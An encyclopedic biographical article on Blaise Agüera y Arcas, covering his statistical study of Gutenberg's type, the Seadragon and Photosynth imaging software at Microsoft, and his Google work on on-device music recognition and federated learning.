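# Blaise Agüera y Arcas: career and work, from Gutenberg's type to Google

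## Princeton and the measurement of Gutenberg's type

Blaise Agüera y Arcas (born 1975) is an American software engineer and researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). At Google he is a vice president, a Fellow (a senior technical rank) and the chief technology officer of Technology & Society, and he leads a basic-research group called Paradigms of Intelligence. He graduated in physics from Princeton in 1998 and drew wide press coverage in 2001 for a computer study of the type of Johannes Gutenberg, the fifteenth-century printer. In 2003 he founded Sand Codex, later Seadragon Software, which made a viewer for very large images. Microsoft bought the company in 2006, and he stayed at Microsoft as the architect of Bing Maps and Bing Mobile until he moved to Google in December 2013. Much of his work since then has been in machine learning: software that takes its behaviour from examples, with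 no programmer writing out the rules. Engineers call the fitted program a model and store it as a long list of numbers called weights. He published two books with MIT Press in 2025, *What Is Life?* and *What Is Intelligence?*

### First jobs and degrees

As a teenager, Agüera y Arcas interned at a US Navy research centre in Bethesda, Maryland, where he reprogrammed guidance software for aircraft carriers to keep the ships steadier at sea. In 1996 and 1997, before finishing his degree, he was a senior software engineer at Real-Time Geometry, a 3D graphics company that MetaCreations Corporation bought. According to the speaker biography for his talk *Computational History In Action* at Microsoft, he wrote patents at MetaCreations on displaying 3D objects at several levels of detail and on compressing video for the internet, and he helped design a 3D laser scanner.

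The biography gives his age as 29, so it dates from 2004 or 2005. He then expected to receive a PhD in applied and computational mathematics from Princeton in 2005. No source shows that Princeton awarded the degree, and later biographical summaries list only the BA.

### What punch-and-matrix casting predicts

Movable type is a stock of small metal blocks, each with one letter in relief. The printer arranges them into a page, prints it, breaks the page up and uses the blocks again. In the usual account of Gutenberg's method, a craftsman first cut the letter on the end of a steel rod, the punch. He struck the punch into a softer metal such as copper, leaving a dent called the matrix. Then he fixed the matrix in a hand mould, poured in a molten lead alloy, removed the letter once it had set, and poured again. In *Gutenberg's Inventions*, written for the International Gutenberg Society, Bangert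 describes the hand mould as a two-part hollow metal box inside a wooden frame. She calls it the heart of the invention and the only part of the printing process for which Gutenberg had nothing earlier to build on.

One punch makes one matrix, and one matrix can make hundreds of letters, so every "i" should have the same outline. The printed letters will still differ a little because ink spreads, paper is uneven, metal wears, and some castings come out better than others, but they will scatter around a single shape. If the founder had four matrices for "i", the shapes should fall into four groups. If he made a fresh mould for every casting, each piece of type should have its own shape. Anyone with good enough photographs of the printed letters can try to tell the three cases apart.

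### The study with Paul Needham

Agüera y Arcas measured Gutenberg's type with Paul Needham, the librarian of the Scheide Library, a private collection at Princeton. They mainly studied Gutenberg's first type, a large square gothic that scholars call the Donatus-Kalender or DK type, after a Latin grammar and a calendar printed with it. Fragments of the grammar and of a German prophetic poem preserve the type in a rough early state. Gutenberg's shop was probably selling both works by 1453, according to the University of Oxford's *The First 20 Years, 1450-1470*, and had a much improved version of the type by the autumn of 1454.

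The two men photographed the pages digitally at high resolution. According to press reports gathered in the Tyndale Society's *Gutenberg dethroned?*, the material was a papal letter of 1456 that sought money to fight the Turks, and two Bibles in the Scheide Library printed with Gutenberg's types. Software then overlaid images of the same letter, and Agüera y Arcas built mathematical models to compare the shapes. Finally, cluster analysis grouped the shapes by measured similarity, without anyone deciding beforehand what the groups were or how many kinds of "i" there should be.

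It found hundreds. Agata and Agata, in *Analysis of the Gutenberg 42-line Bible types aided by type-image recognition* (2022), quote the conclusion that Agüera y Arcas drew in a 2003 book chapter: the printer used many matrices at the same time, or a temporary matrix that he re-formed between castings, or both. When BBC2 broadcast a documentary on the work, the trade magazine Printweek reported that copies of a letter varied within a page, but identical copies appeared on other pages. Reused type should produce this pattern if each block has its own outline, because a block can print only one letter on a page but can be used again on the next.

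The newspapers gave less space to the clustering than to the idea that Gutenberg cast his letters in sand, which is one way a temporary matrix might have worked. The method was common in metalwork at the time, and the founder has to break the mould to get the casting out, so no two letters would match exactly. Princeton University's *Gutenberg's role reviewed* said only that Gutenberg "may have used" sand casting. The clusters are equally compatible with sand casting and with many copper matrices, and no sand mould survives to settle the question. Needham pointed to Italian documents of the 1470s that explicitly mention metal moulds. The conventional method was therefore in use by then, but the documents don't show how type was made in the 1450s.

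The other hypothesis is that the craftsman built each letter by pressing several simple shapes into the mould one after another. The researchers proposed this because photographs taken with light shining through the page showed structures inside the letters that they thought punchcutting could not produce. History of Information's *Computational Analytical Bibliography Makes Typographical Discovery* compares the method to cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of ancient Mesopotamia. The calligrapher Ewan Clayton found this the most interesting part. In *Some recent findings*, he points out that if the hypothesis is right, Gutenberg was mechanising the strokes of the pen and not only the finished letters. The hypothesis relies on different evidence from the clusters, so it could be wrong even if the clustering is correct.

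This work was announced in January 2001 at the Grolier Club, a society of book collectors in New York, though some accounts date it a year earlier. Agata and Agata give 2000, and the Tyndale Society dates its New York Times source to January 2000. But a Princeton University notice of 8 February 2001 says the announcement took place "last month", and the New York Times report is from 27 January 2001. The press also described Agüera y Arcas as 25, and he didn't reach that age until August 2000. The earlier date may come from seminar talks. In the abstract of one undated talk, *Uncovering the origins of printing*, he mentions the "millennium retrospectives" of the past year, which suggests that he was presenting the work by about 2000.

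About 250 scholars and collectors heard the announcement. G. Thomas Tanselle, a leading bibliographer in the audience, called it "a landmark in the study of early typography". The historian Anthony Grafton took it to mean that modern printing developed gradually and through more than one person. Agüera y Arcas likewise argued in his talks that Gutenberg was the first of a series of European experimenters who worked out typography over several decades. Nobody disputed that Gutenberg was the first printer in the West to mass-produce books.

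### Ink, age and the missing comparison

Agüera y Arcas argued that differences in inking could not account for the variations in the printed characters. He and Needham relied partly on the hyphen, one of the simplest printed characters, and argued that neither smeared ink nor worn metal would cause the kind of irregularities they found in it. Some experts told Printweek that the books' age might be enough to explain the differences.

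The recurrence of shapes answers this objection better than the hyphen does. Ink and five centuries of damp affect every sheet differently, so an odd outline that recurs on separate pages must come from the metal type. But the mould need not have caused it. A casting flaw, a slip of the file when the founder trimmed the letter, or a later knock on the edge would also show up wherever that block was printed. To conclude from the differences between blocks that each came from a different mould, one has to know how much blocks from a single matrix differed in a fifteenth-century shop.

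Christoph Reske of the University of Mainz challenged that comparison in *Did Johannes Gutenberg invent the hand mould?* (2021), a shortened English version of an article he published in German in 2015. He judged that the making of the type, the inking and other factors alter a printed letter so much that an algorithm was the wrong tool. Instead, he used a microscope and image-editing software to compare impressions, and a scholar decided whether they were alike. He first recorded letters from fifteenth-century books whose printers had certainly used a hand mould, then letters from two pieces in the DK type, a copy of the bull against the Turks in Berlin and the fragment of the prophetic poem in Mainz. The letters from the later books looked no more alike than Gutenberg's, and what he saw in the early pieces was consistent with the use of punch, matrix and hand mould.

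Reske's criticism is the most serious the study has had. If letters from known hand moulds vary as much as the DK letters do, variation alone cannot rule out the hand mould. But his method relies on a person judging likeness by eye, which reintroduces the discretion that measurement was supposed to remove. His result also shows only that the DK type could have come from a hand mould, not that it came from one matrix per letter, since a founder with a hand mould can use several matrices for the same letter.

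Joseph Dane, a professor of English at the University of Southern California, has raised doubts that apply to both sides. In *Out of Sorts*, Dane (2011) examines how poorly the evidence of Gutenberg's printed letters connects with what is known from other sources, and complains that historians assume devices known from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries were already used in the fifteenth. This is a problem for the conventional account, which relies on what later founders did. A reviewer of his later book, *Blind Impressions*, praised its critique of using type as primary evidence for the history of printing. Agüera y Arcas and Needham had used type this way when they reconstructed a workshop from letter shapes.

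### Tests on the 42-line Bible

Later statistical work has mostly turned from the DK type to the similar but smaller type of the 42-line Bible of about 1455, usually called the Gutenberg Bible. Aureli Alabert, a mathematician, and Luz Rangel, a design researcher, studied a single page, the opening of the Gospel of Matthew. They used only one page because the printer printed all of it at once, so each letter must come from a different piece of type, and no two can match merely because the same piece printed both.

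Alabert and Rangel (2010), in *Classifying the typefaces of the Gutenberg 42-line bible*, measured ten "i"s and 21 "a"s from a microfilm in Seville. A machine traced each letter's outline as a closed chain of short line segments. Software then slid and turned one outline over another until they fitted as closely as possible. For outlines A and B, where A has n points, the leftover difference is

D(A,B) = (1/n) Σ d(p,B)²

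where d(p,B) is the distance from a point p on A to the nearest part of B. Swapping the letters gives a slightly different number, so they averaged the two directions. Scanning the same letter twice produced a difference of at most a millionth of a square millimetre, while different letters were typically ten or more times further apart.

Ten letters are few enough for a computer to try every grouping. Of the 9,330 ways to divide them into three groups, the best left one "i" alone, paired two others and put the remaining seven together. The researchers were confident that there were three groups but less sure which letters belonged in each. The risk of error in separating one of the paired letters from the group of seven could be as high as 0.32.

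There are too many ways to group 21 letters to check them all, so for the "a"s they used a method that starts with every letter alone and keeps merging the closest groups. To decide when to stop, they printed five specimens of each of four letters from new type, with all the specimens of a letter cast from one matrix. They chose the most central specimen of each letter and measured how far away the other four were. Depending on the letter, the furthest was between 1.13 and 2.06 times as distant as the nearest. They took 2.06 as the most variation that one matrix should cause, multiplied it by the smallest distance among the Bible's "a"s, and stopped merging at that distance, which left six groups.

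Alabert and Rangel then checked their result with Dixon's test, which looks for values that do not belong in a set by dividing the gap between the largest value and the next largest by the whole range. One "a" lay 0.1536 units from the centre of a neighbouring group whose own members lay between 0.0972 and 0.1347. The test gave a 27% chance of a gap that size arising by accident, so that letter could have belonged to the group. Another lay at 0.3173, with a chance below one in ten thousand, so they left it out. These checks reduced the six groups to four, with eleven, six, three and one members. Alabert and Rangel concluded that the "a"s on a single page came from at least four matrices.

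Their abstract uses the word "prove", which is a little too strong. The stopping rule applies a ratio derived from sets of four distances to the smallest of 210. The smallest of 210 numbers will usually be lower than the smallest of four, so the limit is too strict and splits letters too readily. Dixon's test partly corrects this, but they ran it on groups the computer had already picked for being tight, which makes any letter outside a group look further away than it is. The control type is also modern, so it cannot show how uneven a fifteenth-century founder's castings were, which was Reske's point. Still, the largest separations are clear. If the groups are real, they look like the products of a few durable matrices, each used to cast many letters. One matrix would have made eleven "a"s, which a sand mould would not do.

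Mari Agata and Teru Agata, working in Tokyo, used a measurement that depends less on the letter's outline. Fifteenth-century printers saved space by putting a short stroke over a letter to show that an "n" or "m" was missing, as in "ū". If one punch carried both the letter and the stroke, the gap between them should hardly change. In *Statistical analysis of the Gutenberg 42-line Bible types*, Agata and Agata (2021) found that the gap varied too widely for the type to have come from a single matrix. Their research also included a printing experiment in March 2017.

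Agata and Agata used a much larger sample for their 2022 report. Character-recognition software located every letter in images of Keio University's copy, and they corrected the results by hand for 46 pages, about 120,000 letters in all. The shop printed this Bible's 40-line pages before its 42-line pages. On the 40-line pages, the gap between letter and stroke stayed within a narrower range, which may mean that the printers added matrices as the job went on. That would be hard to reconcile with a mould broken at every casting, which should have produced the full range from the beginning. Agata and Agata also found no correlation between the sideways positions of strokes and letters, and think it more likely that the founder punched the two separately.

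| Study | Type | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Needham | DK | Lowercase "i" | Hundreds of clusters |
| Alabert and Rangel | 42-line Bible | 10 "i"s and 21 "a"s, one page | Three groups of "i", at least four of "a" |
| Reske | DK, and later books | Microscope comparison by eye | Compatible with the hand mould |
| Agata and Agata (2022) | 42-line Bible | 46 pages, about 120,000 letters | Matrices perhaps added during printing |

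Using separate punches for stroke and letter is similar to the "cuneiform" idea but more limited. It shows a founder assembling a character from two parts, but not building an "a" out of pen strokes. Agata and Agata call their report interim and say they have analysed relatively few types so far.

The claim that Gutenberg's shop used more than one matrix per letter has gained support, at least for the Bible, but the claim that he had no lasting matrices has not. Researchers using software and those using microscopes still disagree about the DK type. Gilbert (2019), in *To Copy, To Impress, To Distribute*, lists sand, "cuneiform" moulds and the traditional punch among the candidates for a process that "we do not yet fully understand". He credits the hand mould to a successor close to the Mainz workshop, whereas Bangert credits Gutenberg. The debate has since widened to include Asia. The Gutenberg-Gesellschaft's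 *Gutenberg-Jahrbuch 2024* opens with an article by Reske on Gutenberg's technique and possible influences from East Asia, and in the next article Volker Benad-Wagenhoff considers whether Gutenberg's metal type was a copy of Korean type. Korean founders cast type in sand decades before Gutenberg, but Needham and Agüera y Arcas found no direct evidence that he had contact with them.

### The Prokudin-Gorsky negatives

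In 2004 Agüera y Arcas turned to aligning another set of old images, the colour photographs Sergey Prokudin-Gorsky took of the Russian Empire early in the twentieth century, before colour film was practical. Prokudin-Gorsky took three black-and-white exposures of each scene in quick succession, through blue, green and red filters. The Library of Congress holds the glass negatives. Tinting the three exposures and overlaying them reproduces the colour if they match, but they rarely do, because the camera shifted slightly between exposures and people and water moved. Agüera y Arcas devised a computational method for combining them, and the Library used it to make colour composites from almost two thousand negatives.

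## Seadragon, Photosynth and Bing Maps, 2003 to 2013

Agüera y Arcas's company made software for moving around without a long wait in images that, like high-resolution scans of the Gutenberg pages, hold far more detail than a screen can show at once. According to The Seattle Times' *Microsoft acquiring Seadragon Software*, he founded Sand Codex in Princeton in 2003, while a graduate student. He moved it to Seattle's Ballard district in January 2004, after his wife received a faculty appointment at the University of Washington. AIGA's speaker biography, *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, gives 2004 as the founding year. The company's patent relies on an application from 5 March 2003, which fits the earlier date, though he could have filed it before setting up the company.

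### Investors and the sale to Microsoft

Agüera y Arcas spent much of 2005 showing the software to libraries and research organisations. One demonstration let the user move smoothly through 800 high-resolution images from a Library of Congress map collection. At a meeting of RLG, a group of research libraries, several members agreed on the spot to test it with him, according to Hanging Together's *SeaDragon and Microsoft*.

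The Seattle Times reported that the company raised at least $2 million in 2005, including a Series B (second-stage) round from Madrona Venture Group, a Seattle investor. Band of Angels, a Silicon Valley fund, invested at least $300,000. A few weeks after the Seattle Times report, Peterson reported in *Seadragon, Microsoft close acquisition deal* that Madrona had invested $2 million. Both reports can be right if the company raised at least $2.3 million that year. After Madrona invested that summer, the company changed its name to Seadragon Software.

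News of the sale to Microsoft came out in January 2006, and the deal closed in February. Neither side published the price. Tom Alberg, a managing director at Madrona, told Peterson that Seadragon had gone to Microsoft to discuss a licence and that the offer to buy the company came "much to our surprise and not our plan". All ten employees joined Microsoft's Live Labs, a new unit for turning research into internet products quickly. Gary Flake, who had started Yahoo's research labs, led the unit.

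### How a multiresolution image works

Seadragon used multiresolution images, which are stored at many sizes and cut into tiles, so that the viewer loaded only what the screen could show. Microsoft's *Deep Zoom File Format Overview* describes a format that Seadragon's later web viewer could read. To create an image in this format, software halves the width and height repeatedly until one pixel is left, then cuts each copy into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels.

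Take an image 32,768 pixels square, a little over a billion pixels. At full size it has 128 rows of 128 tiles, or 16,384. The next copy has 4,096 tiles and the one after that 1,024. Each copy has a quarter as many pixels as the one before, so the whole stack takes up

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3

of the original's space. The smaller copies therefore add about a third, as gasi.ch's *Inside Deep Zoom* (2008) works out, leaving compression aside.

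A screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels is 7.5 tiles wide and about 4.2 tiles high. Its edges rarely line up with the edges of the tiles, so it can touch up to nine columns and six rows, or 54 tiles. That is about one in 300 of the tiles in the full-size image. This count assumes that the software draws tiles at their stored size. If it shrinks tiles from a larger copy to show a size in between, the screen can touch up to 160. Both limits depend on the size of the screen, not the image. A Microsoft engineer called this the key to how Seadragon could handle images of any size over an ordinary connection. For large collections, Deep Zoom also packs many thumbnails into a shared tile, so a single download can bring in a hundred pictures.

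Storing an image as a stack of smaller copies was already a familiar technique in 2003. Sand Codex's patent, *System and method for exact rendering in a zooming user interface*, credits a 1983 paper by Lance Williams with the method of blending two stored sizes to get one in between. Its own proposal was to blend only while the picture is moving, when the eye misses fine detail. Once the user stops, the software redraws the view at exactly the right size and fades it in, so the picture seems to come into focus. Text and line drawings benefit most, because blending spoils their sharp edges.

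The patent also suggests a ratio other than two between image sizes, though Deep Zoom kept a ratio of two. With that ratio, a boundary between tiles stays a boundary in every larger copy, so someone who zooms in on the exact centre of the image needs four new tiles at each step, while most points need one. A ratio such as the square root of 5 moves the boundaries each time, so no point is slow to load at every step.

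### How Photosynth reconstructs a place

Photosynth, Live Labs' first project, combined Seadragon with research by Noah Snavely and Steven Seitz, a graduate student and a professor at the University of Washington, and Richard Szeliski of Microsoft Research. Their paper *Photo Tourism* had described a program that takes an unordered collection of photographs of one place, works out where each photographer stood, and lets a viewer move between the pictures in three dimensions.

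The program starts by finding distinctive points in each photograph, such as the corner of a window, that it can recognise from another angle or in different light. A typical picture has several thousand. It then compares the photographs two at a time to match similar points. Many of these matches are false, since one window looks much like the next, so the program keeps only those that fit a single geometric relation between the two cameras. If fewer than twenty remain, it drops all the matches for that pair.

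Next it has to solve for the camera positions and the locations of the points together. Given a guess at both, the program can predict where each point should appear in each picture and measure how far off it is. It adjusts the guess to make the total error as small as possible:

E = Σ ‖p(Cᵢ, Xⱼ) − qᵢⱼ‖²

Here Cᵢ is the position, direction and focal length of camera i, and Xⱼ is the location of point j in space. The term p(Cᵢ, Xⱼ) is the predicted position of the point in camera i's picture, and qᵢⱼ is where it actually appears. The sum runs over every sighting of every point.

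A poor first guess can lead this search to a wrong answer, so the program begins with two photographs that share many points but were taken from well-separated positions. It adds the pictures that show the most points it has already located, solves again, and repeats until no remaining picture shows any located points. This produces a set of camera positions and a sparse cloud of points, with no solid surfaces.

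To move the viewer from one photograph to another, the software projects both onto a plane fitted to the points that appear in either, then fades between them as the virtual camera moves. Snavely and colleagues also tried a more faithful mesh of triangles, but chose the plane because its distortions were usually less distracting.

The method was slow and left out many photographs. It placed 82 of 120 photographs of the Great Wall of China in a few hours. For Notre-Dame in Paris, it took about two weeks to place 597 of 2,635.

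### What the Seadragon team added

The research prototype could not send large photographs over the internet fast enough for general use. Szeliski writes in *Weaving Your Photos with Photosynth* that Seadragon solved this problem, and that a small group of designers, researchers, developers and managers then built the product around it. They redesigned the controls several times. In the final version, a glowing four-sided outline appeared when another photograph was available near the mouse pointer, and clicking moved the view to that photograph. Gilman, a member of the Seadragon team, likewise writes in *Photosynth* that the product combined the university and Microsoft research with Seadragon's image loading.

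Credit for the patents is divided in a similar way. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists Agüera y Arcas as the sole inventor on the exact-rendering patent from Sand Codex, but lists five co-inventors on a patent for Photosynth-style navigation through images. One of the five is David Gedye, Seadragon's former vice president of products, who later managed the Photosynth programme for years. So Agüera y Arcas has a strong personal claim to Seadragon but shares the credit for Photosynth, whose method for placing the photographs came from Snavely, Seitz and Szeliski.

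### The TED talk and the public release

Live Labs showed Photosynth to specialists and financial analysts in the summer of 2006. The analysts applauded it more than anything else they saw that day, according to The Seattle Times' *Software takes you into world of images*. Most of these demonstrations used prepared collections that one photographer had shot over a day or two, though Agüera y Arcas also showed more than 500 pictures of Notre-Dame from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A preview later that year let the public explore finished collections but not make their own.

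He became known outside the field through a demonstration at the TED conference in Monterey, California, in March 2007. He loaded every page of Dickens's *Bleak House* onto one display and zoomed in to a single word, then moved through a model of Notre-Dame built from photographs. In *Microsoft demos mind-bending photo app*, The Register wrote that it "puts Google to shame".

The talk showed that someone could browse a finished photo collection smoothly. For ordinary users, the hard work would be making one. Microsoft could not begin to find out whether they would bother until August 2008, when it let anyone make a "synth", its word for a finished collection.

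Users had to install a plug-in, which matched the photographs on their own computers and then uploaded the result. Microsoft's *Photosynth Goes Public* (2008) reports that a synth of 95 photographs from Seattle's Space Needle took about 20 minutes to build and upload. The service was free and gave each user 20 gigabytes of storage. Directions on Microsoft's *Photosynth Blends Photos into 3D Landscapes* (2008) reports that so many people tried it at launch that the site was slow or unavailable for several hours.

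In *Photographing Spaces, Not Scenes, with Microsoft's Photosynth*, Roush (2008) called Photosynth the hottest new twist on digital photography, and "almost post-photographic" because it gave up the idea of one definitive picture. But Roush warned that most photographers would need time to get used to recording a space instead of a scene, and apologised to Mac users, who could not view the results.

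Two days before the release, Microsoft (2008) announced that MIT's *Technology Review* had named Agüera y Arcas to its TR35, a list of innovators under 35 picked that year from more than 300 nominees. The company credited him with developing Seadragon and "co-creating" Photosynth. In the magazine's entry, *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, Sauser (2008) gave him more credit, writing that he created Photosynth, although the entry also mentions the earlier research. The award came before the public had made much with the software, so it recognised what the software could do and was expected to achieve.

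### Live Labs closes and the work moves to Bing

In April 2009 Microsoft moved about half of the Live Labs staff to other divisions. A spokeswoman quoted in Computerwoche's *Microsoft looks to get more from Live Labs researchers* said the company wanted more of its research to reach products, and that economic conditions played a part. Observers complained that Microsoft was shrinking one of its most inventive groups. In Huang's *Microsoft Live Labs Reorganization, Questioned by Many, Is Great for Innovation*, Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed and thought the change would make the company more innovative and competitive.

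The remaining half lasted until October 2010, when Microsoft closed Live Labs and moved its 68 people to Bing, its search engine. Flake resigned. Geek Valley's *Microsoft kills Live Labs; leader resigns, team goes to Bing* (2010) puts the original staff at about 130, while The Seattle Times reported about 40 in 2006. The larger figure may include the roughly 100 Microsoft Research employees then affiliated with the lab. A version of Seadragon's viewer for ordinary web pages survived, and MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Live Labs projects lives on* reported a new release about a month after the closure.

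By then synths were already part of Bing Maps (Softpedia, 2010). Agüera y Arcas was at various times the architect of MSN, Bing Mobile and Bing Maps, according to *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (To the Best of Our Knowledge). He led teams working on computer vision, wearable computers and augmented reality, which overlays digital information on a view of the real world. He gave a second TED talk, on Bing Maps, in 2010, and Microsoft made him a Distinguished Engineer, a senior technical rank, in 2011. Sterling, in *Microsoft Photosynth Creator Agüera y Arcas Joining Google*, called him a central figure at Bing Maps but could not tell how much his departure in December 2013 would hurt it in practice.

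### Why Photosynth closed

Sterling also judged that Photosynth had never caught on with mainstream users, and guessed that it might have done better as a phone app a few years later. Microsoft's iPhone app, released in April 2011, gives that guess some support. McGee's *Microsoft’s Photosynth App Goes Worldwide After 6 Million US Downloads* reported its success in the United States within a year. But the app made panoramas, single wide views stitched from overlapping pictures, which are much easier to shoot and understand than a 3D synth. Six million downloads are also weak evidence of how many people kept using it. Microsoft never made an Android version, and it retired the mobile apps in July 2015 (VentureBeat, *Microsoft retires its Photosynth panorama app for iOS and Windows Phone*, 2015).

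The original Photosynth service let users embed synths in their own web pages from the start, but visitors needed Windows and the plug-in to view them, which probably put many off. Neowin's *Microsoft's Photosynth will officially shut down soon* partly blames the fact that people could view the results only inside the app, which is not quite right for the original service.

The developer Eric Stollnitz admitted in Microsoft Research's *A New Spin for Photosynth* that the freedom to move in any direction could also be "overwhelming and confusing". A new version, which Microsoft previewed in the month Agüera y Arcas left, restricted viewers to simple paths, such as a circle around an object or a walk forward through a scene. It was easier to use, but it removed much of the free exploration that had impressed people in 2007.

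Microsoft announced in November 2016 that it would close Photosynth, and shut the site on 6 February 2017. In the notice, preserved in Archive Team's *Microsoft Photosynth*, the company said it adjusts its investments according to how people use its services. Winaero's *Microsoft Photosynth service is no longer available* (2017) took this to mean low usage. That is a reasonable reading, although the notice gives no figures. Some of the code survived in other Microsoft products, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft fully retires Photosynth with website shutdown*.

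Owners could download their panoramas and newer synths with a program for viewing them offline, but Microsoft provided no such viewer for the original synths. Gilman writes that Henri Astre later made old synths viewable again through the Internet Archive, though nobody can add new ones. In *Navigating the Worldwide Community of Photos*, Szeliski, Snavely and Seitz (2013) describe Photosynth as the first of several commercial applications inspired by Photo Tourism, the research behind synths. They say that their work also led them to build a system meant to reconstruct whole cities from photographs shared online.

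## Machine learning on phones at Google, from 2013

In mid-December 2013 the New York Times reported that Agüera y Arcas was leaving Microsoft for Google. People who knew his plans told the paper he would work on machine learning. He confirmed the move in a blog post. Channel Futures' *Prized Microsoft Software Engineer Jumps to Rival Google* quotes him calling Google "a company of grand ambitions and brilliant people" and the choice to leave "the hardest decision of my life". He also wrote that Microsoft's leadership had been "consistently good to me". SiliconANGLE's *Google snags another Microsoft engineer* (2013) guessed that the job would involve language processing and wearable devices.

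At Google he built a research group that a 2024 profile by GESDA, a Geneva science foundation, calls Cerebra. Informa's 2021 speaker biography, *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, lists MobileNets, Coral, federated learning and many Android and Pixel features among the group's public work. MobileNets are image-recognition models small enough for a phone. Coral is a line of circuit boards and plug-in accessories with a Google chip for running models in cameras, sensors and other small devices.

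### Recognising music without a server

One of the Pixel features, Now Playing, shows the name of a song playing nearby without the user asking. Earlier music apps recorded a few seconds of sound and sent it to a server. *Now Playing* (Agüera y Arcas, Gfeller and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Pixel 2 identified songs entirely on the phone.

Running a full recogniser all day would drain the battery, so a tiny model on a separate low-power chip first checks whether music is playing. It has about 8,000 weights and uses less than 10 kilobytes of memory. It makes an estimate every 640 milliseconds and wakes the main processor after several confident estimates in a row. A larger model on the main processor then turns each second of sound into a "fingerprint" of 96 numbers. Its developers trained it on noisy recordings so that it would produce similar numbers each time for the same moment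 of a song and different numbers for other sounds.

The phone then looks for the sequence of fingerprints in a stored database of tens of thousands of songs. A quick search of about 2% of the database picks out likely songs, and a slower comparison of whole sequences chooses between them. Each song takes up less than 3 kilobytes on average, so 10,000 songs fit in 30 megabytes.

The listening chip draws a little under 0.4 milliamps, or about 9.6 milliamp-hours a day. Waking the main processor about 100 times a day adds 13.9 milliamp-hours. The daily total of 23.5 milliamp-hours is 0.9% of the Pixel 2's battery capacity.

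Neither the sound nor the fingerprints leave the phone, and the feature works in airplane mode. The phone can therefore name only songs in its own database. The team accepted about one false alarm per 20 minutes of non-silent audio. At that setting, the detector caught 75.5% of 12,000 stretches of music in test recordings, including some too quiet for a person to hear. The paper lists its eleven authors alphabetically, so Agüera y Arcas's first place does not show that he led the work.

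Speed is another reason to run a model on the phone, especially for a keyboard, where a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the user has typed the word. Training a keyboard model also requires examples of what people type, and those include passwords and private messages. If the examples stay on the phone, the training has to happen there too.

### One round of federated learning

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), Brendan McMahan, Eider Moore, Daniel Ramage, Seth Hampson and Agüera y Arcas proposed a way to train a shared model on data that stays on users' phones, and named it federated learning. They pointed out that people write differently in messages than on Wikipedia, so public text is a poor substitute for what people type on their phones. Typed text also needs no labeling, because the next word the user types is the one the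 model should have predicted.

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random sample of phones and sends each one the current model. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually in many small steps, and sends back the changed weights. The server then averages what it receives, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the value that phone k returns for a weight, nₖ is its number of examples, and n is the total for all the phones in the round. Suppose three phones with 100, 300 and 600 examples return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new value is

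(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.44

A plain average would give 0.37, because it would count the phone with 100 examples as heavily as the one with 600. For every weight in the model, the server instead counts each phone in proportion to its number of examples, then starts the next round with the new model.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging two trained models produces a good one. They trained pairs of models to read handwritten digits, giving each model 600 different examples. The average was better than both models when the two started from the same random weights, but much worse than either when they started from different ones. In federated learning, every phone starts each round from the same model, so averaging has a chance of working.

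### The saving in rounds

Phones upload slowly and can train only while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, perhaps a few times a day. McMahan and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the number of rounds, even if each phone had to compute more. They compared their method with a simpler one in which each phone computes a single step per round. The table gives the number of rounds each method needed to reach the same accuracy.

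| Task | How the data was divided | One step per round | Federated averaging | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | At random | 626 | 18 | 35 times |
| Handwritten digits | Mostly two digits per device | 483 | 173 | 2.8 times |
| Shakespeare, next character | At random | 2,488 | 192 | 13 times |
| Shakespeare, next character | One speaking role per device | 3,906 | 41 | 95 times |
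| Small colour pictures | At random | 3,750 | 280 | 13 times |
| Social media posts, next word | By author | 820 | 35 | 23 times |

The main result was a 10- to 100-fold reduction in communication rounds. The exception was a digit test with a deliberately extreme split, in which most devices held only two digits. The best setting on that test reduced rounds 2.8-fold, and one of the worse settings needed 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as the simpler method. The largest reduction came on the Shakespeare data, which was divided unevenly among 1,146 roles and is closer to what real phones hold. The researchers suspected that a few roles with many lines made the extra local training worthwhile. But on the same task, very many passes over the data between averages could stall or even reverse progress.

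The largest test used ten million public social media posts by more than 500,000 authors. All the experiments were simulations, and they left out phones that send back corrupted results or never reply, as well as data that changes during training.

### First use in Google's keyboard

McMahan and Ramage announced in *Federated Learning* (April 2017) that Google was testing the method in Gboard, its Android keyboard. When Gboard suggested a search, the phone stored the context and whether the user tapped the suggestion. It later trained on that history, but only while idle, plugged in and on a free wireless connection.

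*Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reports that the resulting model improved the suggestions. Gboard had more than a billion installs by then, though that figure does not show how many phones took part in training. McMahan and Thakurta write in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) that Google later used the method for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, "Hey Google" detection and suggested replies in its Messages app.

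### Who invented it

Google Research's official biography of Agüera y Arcas says he "invented Federated Learning". The Santa Fe Institute's biography repeats the claim, but Informa's credits his team.

The publications support the account that credits the team. *Federated Optimization* (Konečný, McMahan and Ramage, 2015), of which Agüera y Arcas was not an author, described phones that keep their data and train one model together, three months before the paper that named the method. The server in this design already weighted each phone's update by the number of examples on that phone. The three researchers tested the idea on public posts by 10,000 people, using a fairly simple model to predict whether a post would get a comment, and left neural networks for later work.

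The 2016 paper extended this to neural networks with a simpler algorithm. McMahan and colleagues cited earlier work that had averaged separately trained models in data centres, and did not claim to have invented averaging. They described their contribution as identifying the problem, choosing a practical algorithm and testing it thoroughly. Konečný's thesis, *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), cites the paper under an earlier title with four authors, including Agüera y Arcas but not Hampson.

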